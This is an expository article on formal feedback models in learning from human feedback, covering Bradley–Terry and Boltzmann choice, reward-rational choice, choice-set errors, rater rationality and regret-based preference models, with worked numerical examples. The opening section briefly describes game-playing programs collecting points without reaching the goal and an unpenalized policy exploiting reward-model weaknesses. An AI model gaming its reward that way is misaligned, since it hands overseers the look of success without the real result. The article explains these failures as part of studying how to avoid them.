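# Formal models of learning from human feedback: what they assume about raters and interfaces, and how they treat written comments

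## The parts of a feedback model

Learning from human feedback is a method of training computer systems in which people judge what a system does and the system adjusts its behaviour to get better judgments. Engineers use it when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Hand-written goals have often failed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes game-playing programs that collected intermediate points without reaching the actual goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A formula for a good summary of a story would be even harder to write, but most people who have read the story can tell a good summary from a bad one.

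Suppose a rater reads a short story, then sees two summaries under the question "Which is better?" Summary A gets the plot right in stiff prose. Summary B reads well but gets the ending wrong. The rater clicks B. The rater may care more about style than accuracy, or may have skimmed the last page and missed the mistake. The click alone doesn't show which, so a system that trains on clicks needs an assumption about how they relate to what raters want. That assumption is its feedback model, a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer for a rater with a given set of wants. Some designers write the rule down, but many inherit the one built into the standard training method.

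### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick its actions or words, usually with some randomness. A *trajectory* is a full sequence of situations and actions, and a *segment* is a continuous part of a trajectory. The *reward function* assigns each behaviour a number that represents how much the rater wants it.

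When behaviour unfolds over many steps, as it does for a robot, Kaufmann and colleagues attach a reward R(s, a) to taking action a in situation s. They then score the whole trajectory by its return:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 over three steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

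The setup is simpler for summaries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the language model's entire reply as one action, so a trajectory has a single step and there is no discounting. If x is the story and y is a summary, the reward function is r(x, y), and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the language model writes y when given x.

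Nobody observes the reward function. What the system has is a *reward model*, an estimate of it learned from people's answers.

The *rater* is the person whose judgments the system learns from, such as a contractor working through several hundred comparisons or a user pressing a thumbs-up button. The *interface* consists of the question, the material on the screen and the available answers. Small changes to it matter. For example, if the screen had a third button marked "about the same", a click on A would probably be stronger evidence of a real preference, because raters who saw little difference could click the third button instead.

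### The standard training sequence

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment very close to the case above, but with Reddit posts instead of stories. They started with a language model trained first to predict text in general and then to imitate human-written summaries. π₀(y|x) denotes the probabilities this starting model gives.

The team first collected comparisons. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the person who wrote the post, and paid raters to pick the better of two. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

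They then fitted a reward model. They took a copy of the language model, gave it an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it so that the summary the rater picked would tend to score higher than the other. The feedback model here is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The training loss is largest when the reward model scores the rejected summary far above the chosen one.

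After that came the policy itself. It writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of the ones that score well. The full score includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

score = r̂(x, y) − λ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r̂ is the reward model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The log term, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With λ = 0.1, if one summary scores 0.23 higher than another, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds in its favour by ten. A lead of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Small errors in the reward model can therefore cause large changes in behaviour.

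Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to stop the policy from settling on one kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that an unpenalized policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really improving.

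The method worked well on Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their feedback to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate people, the figure was 43%. Length explains some of the gain, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their results by roughly five percentage points, but raters still preferred the summaries from the largest one, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

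*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the separate reward model. It rewrites the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it, so the policy can be fitted directly to the comparisons. The policy's training loss still includes the Bradley–Terry assumption about the rater.

### From chess rankings to chatbots

The mathematics of paired comparison is much older than these systems. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1928 wanted to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it took their names. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same model as the two-option case of a general principle about choice, that removing some options from a set doesn't change the relative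 chances of choosing the others.

Work on teaching machines by approval and disapproval developed separately. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches a program at work and sends positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing buttons. The program learns to predict the signal from the situation and the action, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. Trainers had to be able to judge how well the task was done, but they did not need to know how to program or how to do the task themselves.

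According to Kaufmann and colleagues, comparisons entered reinforcement learning in 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning a goal from preferences between behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better one, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Feedback covered less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

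Researchers began training language models on human feedback in 2019. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the standard sequence of imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to a wide range of requests, with a team of 40 contractors. They used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values at large. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT later that year but collected the data slightly differently.

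By late 2026 human feedback was, in Lambert's words, "just one piece of post-training". It was used alongside rewards based on what a program can check, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and judgments by AI models. An AI judgment costs under a cent, while a human comparison costs about a dollar or more. For tasks that no program can check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists pairwise preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on human feedback to align their models and disclose little about the process.

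### Five things to state

A feedback model has to settle five questions, whether or not its designer ever writes the answers down. For the two summaries they look like this:

1. What does the rater judge? It might be accuracy, pleasure in reading, or usefulness to someone who will never see the story.
2. What does the rater know? A rater who has read to the end can catch the mistake in summary B, and one who has seen only the summaries cannot.
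3. Which answers are possible? Here there are two buttons, with no way to call the summaries equal or to decline.
4. How does the rater pick an answer? The rule has to allow for slips and for close calls.
5. How does the learner reason back from the answer to the reward?

Three of the systems above settled these questions quite differently.

| | Knox and Stone, 2009 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
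|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater judges | The latest action or few actions, with their long-term effects | The total reward within a clip of one to two seconds | How faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary |
| What the rater knows | The measure of success, and the behaviour on view | A task description of one or two sentences, and both clips | The post, both summaries and detailed instructions |
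| Possible answers | A positive signal, a negative signal or silence | Either clip, "equally good" or "cannot compare" | Either summary |
| How the rater picks | The signal tracks the trainer's assessment, by standards that may rise over time | Bradley–Terry, plus a 10% chance of a random answer | Bradley–Terry |
| How the learner reasons back | Predict the signal from the situation and action | Find rewards that make the recorded answers probable | Find scores that make the recorded choices probable |

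The assumption in the top row affects the whole design. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer thinks ahead, so that approval of an action already takes its later effects into account. Their program therefore chooses the action with the highest immediate signal and doesn't add up future signals. Christiano and colleagues assumed that an answer reflects only the rewards inside the two clips, so their program has to learn which actions lead to more reward later. If raters in fact look ahead while watching a clip, that program counts later rewards twice.

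A feedback model also needs a rule for silence. TAMER makes no update when the trainer sends nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result. Christiano and colleagues discarded "cannot compare" answers and recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip. They added the 10% allowance for random answers because people make occasional mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, whereas under the plain Bradley–Terry model the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the better clip becomes more obvious.

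Designers and raters can also disagree about what the question means. In an earlier summarisation project, raters favoured summaries that copied passages straight from the text. The trained model learned to copy passages, and raters liked its summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. To improve on that project, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for their 2020 experiment, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback on their work. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. Researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so better instructions could have done little more to improve agreement.

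In the case of the two summaries, a learner can use ordinary probability to reason back from the rater's answer. In a simple version, the learner considers only two reward functions, one that puts accuracy first and one that puts style first, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. A style-first rater clicks B with probability 0.8. An accuracy-first rater clicks B with probability 0.3, since even careful readers sometimes miss a wrong ending. After a click on B, the probability that the rater puts style first is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. If the feedback model instead assumes that accuracy-first raters almost always catch the error, and gives them only a 0.05 chance of clicking B, the same click yields 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94. The standard sequence looks for the single reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable, rather than weighing rival reward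 functions, but a wrong assumption about what raters noticed will bias that search towards style too.

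## Writing down how the rater chooses

The example of the two summaries assumed probabilities of 0.8 for one kind of rater and 0.3 for the other. A working feedback model needs a rule that computes such probabilities from a reward function. The most common rule is Boltzmann choice, under which a rater usually picks the better option and makes fewer mistakes as the difference in reward grows.

### From rewards to probabilities

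One route to the rule starts from Luce's principle about removing options. It implies that each option o has a positive weight, and that the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. Rewards can be negative and weights cannot, so Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, follow the usual practice of making the weight an exponential function of the reward. With a coefficient β to set how careful the rater is, this gives

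P(o) = exp(β r(o)) / Σ exp(β r(o′))

where the sum runs over every option in the choice set. At β = 0 all options are equally likely. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability.

If there are only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference, which makes the Bradley–Terry model the two-option case of Boltzmann choice. If A has a reward one unit higher than B, the rater picks A 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so many systems drop β from the formula, which sets it to 1.

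A designer can check the model's predictions. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so with β = 1 each reward difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. The difference between A and C is then about 2.2, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 90% of the time. Real raters may differ. With a few hundred answers on each pair, a result of 80% for A over C would be hard to attribute to chance and would count against the model.

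A cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, would be worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons, as when accuracy settles one pair of summaries and style settles the next. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that no single set of scores can reproduce a cycle, however much data the designer collects.

The same formula also follows if the randomness comes from differences between raters. Suppose every option has a base reward, and each rater adds a personal amount to it, drawn independently for each option from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Each rater then picks the option with the highest total, without error. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this version. The formula fits a 75% vote for A whether each rater picks A with 75% probability or three quarters of raters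 firmly prefer A.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

In a comparison, the options are on the screen. Someone who grabs a robot's arm or hits its off switch isn't picking from a list, but could have done something else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general method on that observation. The designer first writes down the choice set C, meaning everything the person could have done. The designer then supplies a grounding ψ, which maps each of those options to a trajectory. The grounding is necessary because the reward function scores behaviour, and pressing a switch isn't robot behaviour. The probability of feedback c is

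P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

with the sum over all c′ in C. If an option could stand for several trajectories, ψ gives a probability to each and the formula uses their average reward. The learner then updates its beliefs about the reward function by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r)

Five familiar kinds of feedback fit this scheme.

| Feedback | What the person could have done | What each option stands for |
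|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two trajectories | The trajectory picked |
| Demonstration | Perform any possible trajectory | The trajectory performed |
| Correction | Push the robot by any amount in any direction | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | Off: the motion so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned trajectory |
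| Reward or punishment | Give either signal | Reward: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person had expected it to do |

The first row is the Bradley–Terry model again. The last row is less obvious, because a simpler design would treat the signals as rewards of +1 and −1. Jeon and colleagues chose their version because experiments had shown that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. The drawback is that the designer has to guess what the person expected.

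For example, suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to the kitchen when its owner switches it off. Reaching the kitchen is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. The learner starts with two equally likely reward functions. In one, the rug doesn't matter. In the other, crossing it subtracts 3 from the reward, so carrying on is worth −2. With β = 1, an owner who cares about the rug switches the robot off with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. An owner who doesn't care does so with probability 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27. After the switch-off, the learner updates the probability that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

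What an action implies about the reward function also depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose the owner could also have steered the robot around the rug and on to the kitchen, for a reward of 1 under either reward function. With this third option, the same switch-off raises the probability only to about 0.63, because an owner worried about the rug would more likely have steered the robot than switched it off.

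The scheme also fits evidence such as spoken instructions and the state in which people have left a room. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and descriptions of desirable features.

### The argument for the Boltzmann rule

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They model such a person as making choices that fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. To avoid making further assumptions, Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

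The mathematics is short. Maximise −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and the average reward equalling the best reward minus ε. Introduce a multiplier β for the reward constraint and μ for the other, and set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

−log p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + μ = 0

Solving for p(c) gives a probability proportional to exp(β r(c)), which is Boltzmann choice. The multiplier β depends on the shortfall. With two options worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.1 means the rater picks the better one 90% of the time, so β is ln 9, or about 2.2. A shortfall of 0.25 gives β = 1.1, and a shortfall of 0.5 means the rater chooses at random, with β = 0.

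This shows what a designer who knows only a person's average shortfall should assume, but it is weaker as a description of people. Someone who really accepted anything above a threshold wouldn't care which acceptable option they got, whereas under the Boltzmann rule a better option is always more likely than a worse one.

### Steady wants and independent slips

The formula contains a single reward function that stays the same for as long as the rater works. Raters who learn from the examples they see, or change their minds about what matters, break this assumption. A designer can check for this by repeating some questions later in the session. Random mistakes should change the answers in both directions about equally often. If the later answers shift consistently towards shorter summaries, for example, the rater's reward function has probably changed.

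The learner also has to combine many answers. Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, which is correct only if the rater's slips are independent. In the two-summary example, one click on B raised the probability of a style-first rater to 0.73, and three independent clicks like it would raise it to 0.95. But a rater who missed B's wrong ending once, and then sees B next to three other summaries, will repeat that mistake three times, so the three clicks together provide little more evidence than the first. Errors that cluster by rater or by story are a sign that the slips are not independent.

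Independence also fails when people can choose which kind of feedback to give, as the robot's owner could by steering the robot or switching it off. For that case, Jeon and colleagues propose modelling two choices, first the kind of feedback and then the feedback itself. In their simulations, a robot that took the first choice into account learned more from the same feedback than one that ignored it. It learned less than the other robot when the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random and it still treated that choice as informative.

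### Options the rater never considered

A shop sells a cheap, plain pack of peanuts and an expensive pack with flashy packaging and fewer nuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot whose model assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this example to introduce errors about the choice set, then measure their effect. Their simulated people demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava, always giving the best route from a limited set. The robot inferred the reward function while assuming a different set. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set.

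Median regret was zero for every kind of error, but average regret varied widely. When both sets contained the best route, average regret was close to zero whether the robot's set was too small (0.04) or too large (−0.04, a slight gain). These two averages are equal and opposite because swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if both orders are equally likely and the person would give the same feedback from either set.

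The robot did worse when it assumed the person had a better route available than any they really had. Average regret was 0.23 if the robot's set of routes also included all of the person's real options. If the set left some of them out, average regret rose to 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. In such cases, the route the person chose could be the worst one in the robot's set. The robot then inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when they wanted the opposite.

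Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes that worst case less likely. It doesn't remove the risk, since the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too large a set. A robot in another of their simulations made the same mistake. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that stayed clear of the lava, and its regret was 0.67.

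The robot can detect some of these errors. If a person does something outside the assumed set, which the model gave probability zero, the robot can stop and fall back on a safe default. When the person's choice lies in both the assumed set and the real one, as with the peanuts, the robot can't detect the error from that choice alone.

### How careful is the rater?

Steering a robot through a task is usually harder than saying which of two routes looks better, so a single β probably doesn't fit both. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for each kind of feedback. They told people which reward function to pursue, so that any randomness in the feedback had to come from the person, and then chose the β that made the feedback most probable.

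In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. If the learner assumes β = 1, this slip has a probability of 27% under the true reward function. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so a single slip nearly rules out the true reward function. A learner that assumes too low a β mostly stays unsure for longer. They therefore advise guessing low when no good estimate is available.

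Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who guided an agent around a grid with deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons about routes. Fitting β improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it stopped relying on demonstrations that people found hard to give. Jeon and colleagues had found in simulation that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons later, but they treated both as free of error. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when β is low.

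The calibration step requires people to adopt a made-up goal and pursue it as they would their own, a weakness that Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. This may work for routes on a grid, but it is harder to imagine a rater following an instruction to care about style exactly twice as much as accuracy.

### Near-copies

Luce's principle, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Suppose summaries A and B have equal rewards, so each is chosen half the time. Now replace B with two near-copies that differ only by a comma. All three rewards are equal, so the Boltzmann rule gives each summary a third of the choices, and A's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But a second version of B gives real raters who like A no reason to abandon it. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960.

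Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann rule with people recruited online. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally long paths around it, one on each side, and 47.5% took the left path. A second group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the original right path. The rule predicted that the left path's share would drop to 23%, but 41% took it. The experiment was small, with 37 people in the second group, but the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

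Their alternative, called LESS, divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options surround it. Two identical copies of B then share one option's weight, and A's probability returns to one half. LESS predicted 47.5% for the second group, which was closer to the result. It did less well in a later test in which 12 people guided a robot arm. Bobu and colleagues checked how much the inferred reward changed when they varied the sample of alternative movements used in the calculation. LESS was usually steadier when learning from one demonstration and a small sample, but the Boltzmann rule was steadier when learning from all 12 people at once. LESS also requires the designer to define similarity.

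For language models, assuming Boltzmann choice is risky when questions have more than two answers. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. Each question shows two interchangeable answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its vote evenly, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that assumes Boltzmann choice then scores the less popular kind higher, by ln(0.4 / 0.3), or about 0.29. If each question showed one answer of each kind, the model would score the popular kind higher.

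Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with a real reward model, though they used GPT-4 in place of human raters and tested only one prompt. The simulated raters chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices correctly in about 70% of tests when it was trained on pairs of answers. Its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing, when it was trained on choices among three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer.

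Even when raters compare answers in pairs, the number of ways to word an answer can skew some training methods. These methods skip the reward model and treat the policy's own probabilities as the rewards. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer an answer that can be worded in 10 ways to one that can be worded in 100. A policy fitted to their pairwise choices with such a method produces the preferred answer only 13% of the time. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers.

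The same flaw affects AI systems that choose from a list, such as software that picks which tool to use. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, added five paraphrases of a wrong option to each list, and one model's accuracy fell to 57%. Lowering each option's score according to how many near-copies it has, much as LESS does, brought accuracy back to 74%. This correction needs no retraining and could in principle be added to a feedback model, though the experiment included no human raters.

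### Is an approximation good enough?

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to the whole approach, arguing that feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can judge things that a novice can't, a doctor may assess a medical system more carefully than most people assess a phone assistant, and a rater's energy and knowledge change during a session. A fixed formula with one β captures none of these differences. They concede that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and that realistic ones would probably make learning harder. The paper poses 18 research questions but offers no replacement formula.

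Defenders of the simple model make modest claims for it. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defends it because it gives a simple training loss, but says that human values are not literally single numbers. On this view, the model only has to rank answers well enough to improve the policy, and the success of systems trained this way is evidence in its favour.

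Experiments by Ghosal and colleagues help show how far that defence holds. They simulated people with systematic biases and let the learner fit β as if the biases were ordinary noise. Fitting helped with short-sighted people and with people who attended only to the most intense moments, but not with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a learner that knew the true bias often did much better. So fitting β can reduce some systematic errors, but not reliably, and the designer usually doesn't know which biases the raters have. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise accepts that the Boltzmann rule is useful but argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of human limits.

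Work from 2025 and 2026 offers several ways to relax or replace the Bradley–Terry model. The simplest is to ask for ratings and train the reward model to predict them. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared this method with Bradley–Terry on the same answers, which annotators had both rated and compared, and the rating method performed much better. Earlier work had found little difference in models of about 70 billion parameters, so the advantage may depend on model size. The comparison data also left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, because the basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ties first among the limitations of Bradley–Terry.

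*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) still uses comparisons but gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, which relaxes the assumption that every comparison is equally noisy. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic curve of fixed width.

Cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, require a bigger change because no set of scores can represent them. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow them. Nash learning from human feedback drops scores and treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that raters prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a related solution from voting theory, which is a random mix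 of answers that no other mix beats, on average, in majority votes.

A designer who keeps the Bradley–Terry model can at least find out how it treats the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines whether any set of scores could have produced the comparisons, which most earlier theory assumed. *Mind the Gap* provides learning guarantees that hold even when no set of scores could have produced them, with an extra term for the remaining error.

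## Deciding what the rater judges, sees and believes

The formulas so far turn the reward of each option into the probability that the rater chooses it. For a summary, the reward is a single number. A video clip of a vehicle is harder to score, because it usually starts partway through a task and stops before the end. The rater might judge only what happens in the clip, or might also consider what it leads to. Some of the behaviour may be out of sight, so the rater has to guess. A learner that makes the wrong assumption about any of this can draw false conclusions even when the rater answers carefully.

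### Outcomes or decisions

Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point and disappears once the van collects it, and reaching the destination adds 50 points. In one clip, the van makes three moves towards the destination. In the other, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins.

In the usual feedback model, a rater compares clips by their *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. The direct route has a partial return of −3, and the detour has −3 + 2 = −1. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, that the rater will pick the detour.

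Most people would probably pick the direct route. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a model that scores the decisions in a clip instead. Let V*(s) be the total reward that perfect play would still earn from situation s. If every move has a predictable result, then

segment regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

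Regret is the reward that the van's decisions lost. From the start, the best route would take six moves and earn 50, so V*(start) is 44. The direct route ends three moves from the destination, where V* is 47, so its regret is 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0. The detour ends nine moves away, where V* is 41, so its regret is 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4. Lower regret is better, and the Bradley–Terry formula now gives the direct route a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98.

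Knox and colleagues give another example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car avoiding a crash but getting scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so partial return is higher for the car about to hit the wall. In chess, where the reward comes at the end of the game, partial return can't separate good moves from bad ones in a clip that stops before then.

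If actions can have random results, the regret formula has to change so that bad luck doesn't count as a bad decision:

segment regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps in the clip, and Q*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. A third measure keeps the luck in. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, define it as

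change in expected return = [partial return + V*(end)] − V*(start)

Without randomness, this is segment regret with the sign reversed, so it also favours the van's direct route with probability 0.98. The two measures can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100, so buying one loses 1 on average. One clip shows a person buying a ticket and winning, and the other shows a person walking past the shop. The winner has a partial return of 98 and a change in expected return of 98, so both of those models almost certainly favour the winner. Buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether or not it wins, so the regret model favours the person who walked past, with probability 0.73.

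Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question. Researchers have since trained raters to follow a chosen model.

The regret model assumes that raters recognise good play, which is doubtful for a novice watching chess. It also slows learning, because V* depends on the reward function, so the learner has to re-estimate V* each time it revises its reward estimate.

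### Testing the two models on people

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions said that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. After driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

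Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and see which predicted the answers better. They removed 58 participants who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences.

The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the answers people actually gave. A model that assigns every answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 54% and 56% for a typical answer. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers well.

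A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start, the end and the rewards in between, lowered the loss to 0.55. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on V*(end) and −0.53 on V*(start). The partial return model would set both to 0, and the regret model would set them to 1 and −1. The participants therefore gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to what it earned on the way, but gave its starting position only about half the weight that the regret model predicts.

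Better prediction also led to better driving when data was scarce. Trained on batches of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always produced it.

The researchers chose many of the pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the difference in loss might be smaller on ordinary pairs. On the other hand, the partial-return model did worse than chance after the first round of data collection, and the researchers collected a second round specifically to help it. The results also come from one small game whose rewards the participants had been taught, whereas real raters apply their own.

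### Better than what?

Regret compares each decision with the best one available, but people who train an animal or a program often seem to compare the decision with what the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

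The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others saw an alright dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and others saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. The researchers compared the ratings for its first step, which was identical in all three groups. On average, people who had watched the bad dog rewarded the step, which was an improvement, with a rating of 9.8, while those who had watched the alright or good dog punished it, with ratings of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

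MacGlashan and colleagues model such a rating as the *advantage* of the action over the learner's current policy π:

A(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here V^π(s) is the average total reward if the learner carries on as usual from situation s, and Q^π(s, a) is the average if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about 1 and earns praise if the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but it has an advantage of about −1 and earns punishment if the learner nearly always takes the best. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as that action becomes a habit, which would explain why trainers praise a behaviour less once the learner has mastered it. Regret can't explain praise for the middle action, because under regret every action except the best is a loss.

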